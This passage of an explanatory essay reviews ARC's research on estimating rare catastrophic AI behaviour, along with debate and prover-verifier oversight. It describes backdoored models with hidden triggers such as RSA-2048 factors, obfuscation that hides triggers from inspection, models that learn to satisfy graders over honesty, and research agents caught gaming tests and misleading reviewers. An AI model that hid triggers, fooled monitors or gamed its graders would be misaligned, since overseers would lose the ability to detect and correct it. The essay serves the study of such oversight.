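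When another model reworded that question without changing its meaning, the estimate rose to 1.5 × 10⁻³, 300 million times higher. A tester could check the higher figure in an afternoon, since 10,000 responses should include about 15 harmful ones. The researchers found that rewordings with high estimates produced harmful answers after fewer attempts. So sampling can confirm that a model is dangerous, but not that its chance of giving a harmful answer is as low as one in a trillion, which is the kind of estimate a developer would need for release.

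Importance sampling can also underestimate the probability of failure by missing one of the ways a model fails. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. Suppose a model fails in one way with probability 10⁻⁹ and in another with probability 10⁻⁷. If the altered model almost never fails in the second way, a tester will probably see only the first and report 10⁻⁹, about 100 times too low. The samples could agree closely, so the tester would see no sign of the problem. In rare cases, the altered model does fail in the second way, and the correction then gives that one sample an enormous weight.

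### Two answers that fit the same sample

An estimate based on structure can be made without searching for failures, but its assumptions also need checking. In Matolcsi's example of prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, each property appears twice in 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is 8 × 10⁻¹².

Now suppose that the properties tend to occur together and the true probability is 10⁻⁵. This would mean that one in 20 of the extremely untrue prompts also has the other two properties. The chance that 10,000 prompts contain no joint case is then

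(1 − 10⁻⁵)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

If the properties are independent, the chance of seeing no joint case is almost exactly 1. Seeing none is therefore likely under both hypotheses, and should raise a tester's odds in favour of independence by only about 10 percent. Yet the catastrophe rates under the two hypotheses differ by a factor of 1.25 million. At a billion queries a day, there would be one catastrophe every four months if the properties are independent, and about 10,000 a day under the other hypothesis.

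A larger sample would settle this example. If the rate were 10⁻⁵, 300,000 prompts would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one joint case. But if they included none, the tester could conclude only that the rate was probably below 10⁻⁵, and that limit is more than a million times higher than the estimate based on independence.

### Tests that cover part of the gap

Testers can try an estimator on more common events of the same kind. If a detector scores each output for harm, they can lower the score that counts as a failure until failures are common enough to count, then raise it step by step and watch how the estimator's error changes. An error that stays the same from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹ gives some reason to trust the estimator at 10⁻¹⁰, but one that grows at each step, as the recombining method's did, is a warning. In random networks, estimators have already given useful figures for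 threshold events too rare for a sampler with the same budget to observe. But in a trained model, the rarest harmful outputs may have a different cause from the common ones, such as deliberate deception rather than careless mistakes.

Testers can also check quantities inside the network. ARC imagines a detector that flags an action only when 20 features are all unusually strong. If each feature is strong on one input in 100 and all are independent, the probability of a flag is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. That is too rare to observe, but if the features are independent, any two should also be strong together on one input in 10,000. A billion runs should then contain about 100,000 such cases for each of the 190 pairs, about 1,000 for each group of three, and about 10 for each group of four. Testers could compare these predictions with the actual counts.

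The estimate could pass all of these checks and still be badly wrong. Suppose that on one input in 10 billion, a single cause makes all 20 features strong at once. The rate for each pair would rise by one part in a million and the rate for each group of four by 1 percent, and neither change would be detectable in a billion runs. But the probability of a flag would be 10⁻¹⁰ instead of 10⁻⁴⁰, enough for one catastrophe every ten days on average at a billion queries a day. The cause could be, for example, the model's conclusion that it has an opportunity to cause harm.

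Testers can check estimates at much lower probabilities by planting a failure in a network, because they then know the answer without sampling. For example, they could train a model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a certain 12-digit code, then define a distribution of prompts with random codes. The intended failure rate is 10⁻¹², and one run with the right code confirms that the failure exists. But the model may also respond to similar codes. If it responds to every code that differs in one digit, there are 108 more triggers and the true rate is 109 times higher. Testers could avoid this uncertainty by writing the check for the code into the parameters by hand, but the network would then be less like a trained one.

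A fair test would also need many networks. ARC gives the example of a function with N possible inputs that is equally likely to output 0 on all of them or to output 1 on exactly one, when it is too hard to work out which. A reasonable estimate of how often it outputs 1 is 1/(2N). The true rate is either 0 or 1/N, so the estimate is wrong for every such function but right on average. Testers could judge it only by its results over a large collection of these functions.

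How the test collection is built also matters. In another of ARC's examples, a model behaves catastrophically when its input solves a logic puzzle made of many clauses, each of which a random input satisfies with probability 7/8. For 100 clauses, treating them as independent gives a probability of (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million, that a random input solves the puzzle. This figure is exactly right on average for randomly generated puzzles, but it could be far too low if training has selected a puzzle with unusually many solutions. An estimator that ignored training could therefore pass a test on randomly planted puzzles and fail on models whose puzzles came from training. ARC hopes to avoid this by having the explainer E follow the training process.

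ARC also argues that estimates don't have to be precise to be useful. A deceptive model sometimes causes a catastrophe deliberately, so its catastrophe rate should be much higher than that of a harmless model, which is very unlikely to cause one by accident. Telling the two apart is easier than estimating either rate accurately, and it is also easier to test. Testers could plant failures in half of a set of otherwise similar models and check whether the estimator gives those models higher rates.

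### A trigger that testers cannot produce

All of these tests rely on failures that testers can observe, approximate or plant. None of them would work on Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048. Testers can't work out those factors, but the model can recognize them by multiplying two numbers and comparing the result with RSA-2048.

If the two factors are about equally long, as is usual, there are around 10³⁰⁵ primes of the right length. Inserting random primes of that length into the prompt would therefore trigger the catastrophe with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁵. Observing more common events doesn't help, because nothing would make the model behave badly when the factors are wrong, so a forecast based on its most dangerous queries would have nothing to extrapolate from.

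If testers found the check inside the network, they could force it to come out true. But this could also produce bad behaviour in a harmless model, such as one that had learned to predict what a hostile opponent would do.

ARC acknowledges that widening the distribution of inputs won't catch every model of this kind. A deceptive model could pick a cryptographic puzzle that it predicts someone will solve, or rely on a prediction about society that its testers would never think of. ARC hopes to understand the inputs "as well as the AI system" does. If the model can predict that it will one day meet an input on which it would act catastrophically, the estimate should take that prediction into account. For the RSA-2048 model, the relevant figure would then be the probability that the model itself assigns to the factors appearing, which might be close to 1.

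ARC has no method for doing this and notes that the task is closely related to its older problem of finding out what a model knows. Matolcsi thought this made the plan circular. If the aim is to extract a probability the model uses in its plans, he saw little difference between that and extracting any other belief the model would hide, and no reason why calculations about input distributions should help.

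Hilton has suggested that testers might define a distribution by a condition, even if they can't produce any examples from it. His example is the set of inputs that a hash function turns into a long string of zeros. Here, the condition would be that the prompt contains two numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048. An estimator that could work with this condition should return a probability close to 1 instead of 10⁻³⁰⁵. A person or an automated search would still have to come up with the condition.

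Nobody could check that answer by running the model, but testers could try the same estimator on a number of their own. They could multiply two large primes and train a model to misbehave when it sees the factors. They would then give the estimator the model and the product, but not the primes. If it returned a probability close to 1, they could confirm the answer by entering the primes. Success would show that the estimator can handle a trigger it can't produce, at least when told which condition to consider, but testers wouldn't know that condition if a model had developed its own trigger.

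## Can the system that writes the explanation be trusted?

If a model has developed its own trigger, testers may never think to test for it. An AI system might find the trigger by studying the network and explaining what would activate it. But developers want such explanations because they can't tell whether capable AI systems are trustworthy, and the system that writes the explanation may be just as capable. Whether this plan is circular depends on what kind of system writes the explanation and how much of the explanation someone else checks.

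Gradient descent can fit the string π without having any goals. It lowers the score that the researchers wrote, so any fault in the score carries over into π. For example, if the score also rewards low estimates, the search leaves out facts that would raise them. Developers have to trust the score, but it is short enough for people to examine. If the explainer E is itself a large trained model, the problem becomes circular again, because nobody would understand that model either.

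People can trust a formal proof written by an AI system whatever the system's goals are, because a proof checker rejects every false step. The system could mislead them only through the statement it chose to prove, and they can read that statement.

The difficult case is a language model that explains a network in ordinary language. Researchers can test some of its claims by changing the network and seeing what happens, but they have to accept the rest without testing them.

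### How often AI explainers are wrong

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) measured an AI agent's error rate on 84 small transformers built to carry out known programs, so they had correct explanations to compare against. They gave the agent the part of each network that carries out the program and asked what each component was for. The agent observed a component, proposed a role for it, designed an intervention to test the proposal, and tried again if the test refuted it.

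The agent ran on four language models. It assigned at most 79 percent of components to the right one of five broad roles and correctly identified at most 83 percent of overall tasks. Its detailed descriptions of components were worse, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1.

In a sample that people checked by hand, the three strongest models nearly always proposed roles that fitted their observations. Most errors came from the tests. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52 percent of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 93 percent of its attempts but designed weaker tests.

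Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing any steps. It intervened on the network in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and guessed the task from the examples without loading the network in the other 4. It still identified as many tasks correctly as the structured agent, so its score did not show whether it had examined the network.

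Good results on the small networks did not always carry over to an ordinary language model. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the best descriptions on the benchmark, but it did poorly at explaining ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Human judges rated seven of its descriptions wrong, and it often mistook signals that accompany the answer for causes of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight right and two partly right. Ten components are a small sample, but a developer who chose an explainer by its benchmark score would have chosen the worst one for this network.

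Most networks have no known correct explanation, so researchers often judge a system's explanations against ones published by humans. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, did this on six tasks, and their agent seemed to compete well with the experts. But Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, could reproduce one of the published explanations from memory. When Haklay and colleagues mixed random noise into the agent's experimental results on that task, its accuracy dropped sharply once the results were more than 70 percent noise, so it was not relying on memory alone.

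Some of the human explanations were also doubtful. Researchers had described one component of a small Pythia model as attending to the previous word, but it attended most to that word in only 42 percent of 150 examples. An AI system that described this component more accurately would have received a lower score.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require a human answer for comparison. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the network's output. By this measure, the agent grouped components better than chance on every task they tested, but worse than the experts on average. The test can show that two components belong together, but not that the agent has described their job correctly.

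### Learning to please the grader

These errors look like ordinary mistakes. An explainer could also mislead its readers deliberately, and a score for convincing explanations would not discourage it.

Training can create a related problem. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether models learn to do what their grader rewards instead of what their developers want. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capability-focused training run with no safety training, and further trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse.

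Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. For an early version of o3, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 40 percent of the time, and the other copy did so 24 percent of the time. For a late version, the rates were 87 and 9 percent. The trend towards doing what the copy believed the grader rewarded also appeared on average across 14 coding tests, though its strength varied from test to test.

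None of these models was explaining a network, but developers who train a language model to write explanations have to grade them, which creates the same incentive. Where the grader can tell right from wrong, a model that tries to describe the network correctly gives the same answers as one that writes whatever the grader will accept. The two can differ on claims the grader can't judge, which are the claims developers most need an explainer for.

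ARC hopes to eventually use explanations to detect when a model scores well for the wrong reasons, an approach it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. Nobody has turned this hope into a precise conjecture, and Winer admits he can't begin to say how it would work.

### Debate

Developers could instead have AI systems check each other. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method for this, called debate, in 2018. Suppose an AI system, Alice, writes a large change to a program. A second system, Bob, claims that one function in the change returns a wrong value. Alice defends the function by tracing through it, and Bob disputes one step of the trace, about how a library behaves. They continue until they disagree about something small, such as which version of the library is installed. A person checks that fact and declares a winner without reading the rest of the program.

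In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little the judge has to read. In a dispute about a computation, Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the result of that step and its two inputs. For a circuit of s gates, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 43 bits for a trillion gates.

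Debate works only if Bob can find the mistake in Alice's argument. Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime when it is really the product of two secret primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims of each one that it contains no factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to see that the number isn't prime, so they know at least one of her ten claims is false. But neither can factor the number, so Bob doesn't know which claim to challenge, and Alice will probably win. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and they have also seen it in experiments with human debaters.

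Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that Bob can win without finding the mistake:

1. Alice breaks her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim, with larger rewards each round, until a person judges the last one.

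Alice gains only if she correctly guesses the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more when the error is larger. In the example of the ten ranges, Bob can give each claim a 10 percent chance of being false. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't reliably pick a claim for which Bob's estimate is far off.

The main theorem shows that Alice can win against any Bob if her answer is correct, she knows the answers to her subclaims, and her argument is stable. It also shows that if she gives wrong answers, some Bob can keep her average reward low using a limited multiple of her computing power. That multiple includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. The factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split her argument into very few subclaims at a time.

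Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

where ρ is a fixed number, preferably small. An earlier version of the theorem contained an error that came from its definition of stability, and three of the researchers later found and corrected it.

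*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. Bob can either pick a subclaim to dispute or show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the earlier protocol's holds only on average.

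Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support some conclusion, and says that 66 of them do. If most of the 99 don't support it, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one at random. If her argument has five layers like this, a single debate has about a one-in-1,000 chance of exposing the lie, and 3,000 debates would expose it with about 95 percent probability. Checking everything would mean examining 99⁵ claims, or about 9.5 billion. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support the conclusion, a single error would overturn her claim of a majority. The value of ρ then rises from about 4 to 50, and Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive.

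This restriction is a serious problem for the explanations ARC has in mind. The estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ for the three-condition catastrophe depended on every claim of independence, and one false claim could make it wrong by a factor of a million. If an explanation depends on a billion claims and any one of them could overturn the conclusion, ρ is a billion. If only one claim is false, Bob's random pick has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better in such a case if it can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts. Debate would therefore reject many fragile estimates even when they were correct, which is safe but would leave the developer without an estimate.

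In all of these protocols, the human judge must be able to settle the final step but doesn't have to follow the whole argument. Nayebi (2025) points out in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* that the theory also requires the judge to be correct and unbiased. A program can settle the last dispute if it is about one step of arithmetic, but the judge has to understand the question if it is about whether some action counts as a catastrophe.

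### Debate and prover-verifier training in practice

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people who were not experts in the subject. The participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, only slightly above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI system argued for one of the statements.

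Among AI judges, accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85 to 79 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers a possible reason for such differences, based on code and logic problems. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. When it didn't help, judges did much less of their own checking after hearing a critic. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable improvement.

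Debate can also be part of training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When they also trained the model to act as a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6 percent without the critic, 74.7 percent with it, and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the true answers.

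In early experiments, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this, but also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in a similar way.

Prover-verifier training aims to make a model's explanations easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small verifier model to predict whether solutions to maths problems were correct. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that fooled it, and repeated the process over several rounds. People with limited time then checked the solutions. As training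 went on, they became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's, so the training had also produced a prover that was better at fooling people.

Training a model to be both correct and easy to check can make it less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a way to avoid this loss. One model solves the problem, and a second learns to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it, while keeping the answer the same. The system kept its accuracy, but no one has yet carefully tested whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check.

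### Networks that hide their structure

Even a trustworthy explainer could fail if training scrambled the network's structure beyond reading. One kind of scrambling, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody with realistic computing power can tell their scrambled versions apart. Winer describes a stronger property, in which the code reveals nothing beyond its input-output behaviour. Cryptographers proved in 2001 that this is impossible for some specially constructed programs, but indistinguishability obfuscation is enough to hide a trigger.

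Suppose a generator stretches any 128-bit input into 256 random-looking bits, and a program behaves well unless the generator turns the program's input into a particular 256-bit string, t. The generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings. If it can't produce t, the program always behaves well, so its scrambled version looks like that of a harmless program. If it can produce t, some input makes the program misbehave. With a secure generator, nobody can tell whether t is a string it can produce, so nobody can tell the dangerous program from the harmless one.

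ARC's *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies the problem as a contest in which an attacker plants a hidden behaviour with a randomly chosen trigger. The defender gets the program and one input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. With unlimited computing power, defending a class of programs is exactly as hard as learning programs of that class from examples. With limited computing power, defence is easier than learning, but impossible if the class is rich enough to include scrambled programs.

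Large neural networks can compute such programs, so no practical method that inspects only the finished weights can work on every network. This worst-case result doesn't imply that gradient descent would ever produce a scrambled network. But ARC wants its estimates to hold even in the worst case, because developers would train the network to lower those estimates.

ARC proposes that E record structure during training, so that it never has to unscramble anything. Winer suspects this is connected to the idea that π should be a compressed description of the network, since a short program that rebuilds the network might amount to a record of how training made it. He says ARC doesn't fully understand the connection.

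Watching training would be demanding for developers. Running E could double the computation, and they would have to run it throughout training or keep enough records to repeat the run exactly, including the data in order and every random choice. Anyone with only the finished weights, such as an outside inspector or someone who downloaded an open model, couldn't use the method. If developers started from an existing model, E would have to cover that model's training too.

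A network could also learn to run code that was already scrambled in the training data. E could record that the network learned the code but not what the code does. ARC could reply that the network wouldn't have that information either, so it couldn't deliberately plan around the hidden trigger, but whoever wrote the code could still activate it.

### AI systems that do the research

ARC's researchers already use AI systems extensively and plan to automate as much of their work as they can. But Christiano warns that AI systems' conceptual work may remain "slop" aimed at short-term performance, and that people may struggle to understand AI-written solutions in new areas quickly enough to trust them.

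AI systems can already do some alignment research when there is a reliable way to score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing and testing training methods and building on one another's results.

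Before each trial, the agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and it couldn't change the paper after seeing the result. One monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another rejected the method if the code differed materially from the paper. People could therefore read what an agent had tried without having to fully trust its description.

Chen and colleagues also hid one test for each behaviour from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden tests. The improvements also appeared in most open-ended conversations with an automated auditor, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised only one test instead of several, their methods did not generalise.

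The best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven behaviours for which people had proposed ideas. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and because the winning method was chosen for having the best of about 150 noisy scores.

Of the 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating that the monitors caught. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In 10 it made training data that imitated the tests, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the 39 methods became the reported method for any behaviour. But Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the suspected cheating, so the reviewer may have shared the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that the agents weren't trying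 hard to avoid detection.

The narrower title of another version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), fits the evidence better. All ten behaviours already had tests, and the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Chen and colleagues cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) for the argument that automated researchers can be dangerous in such research because flawed human judgement may let their errors pass.

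ARC's research includes both kinds of work. A computer can measure an estimator's error on random networks, and Lean can check a proof or counterexample, so researchers can give these problems to AI systems without having to trust them much. But an AI system rewarded for low error could return an estimator that relies on unseen inputs resembling seen ones. That estimator might do well on every test network and still miss a rare trigger. Until ARC has a formal definition of "mechanistic", someone has to read the estimator to rule this out.
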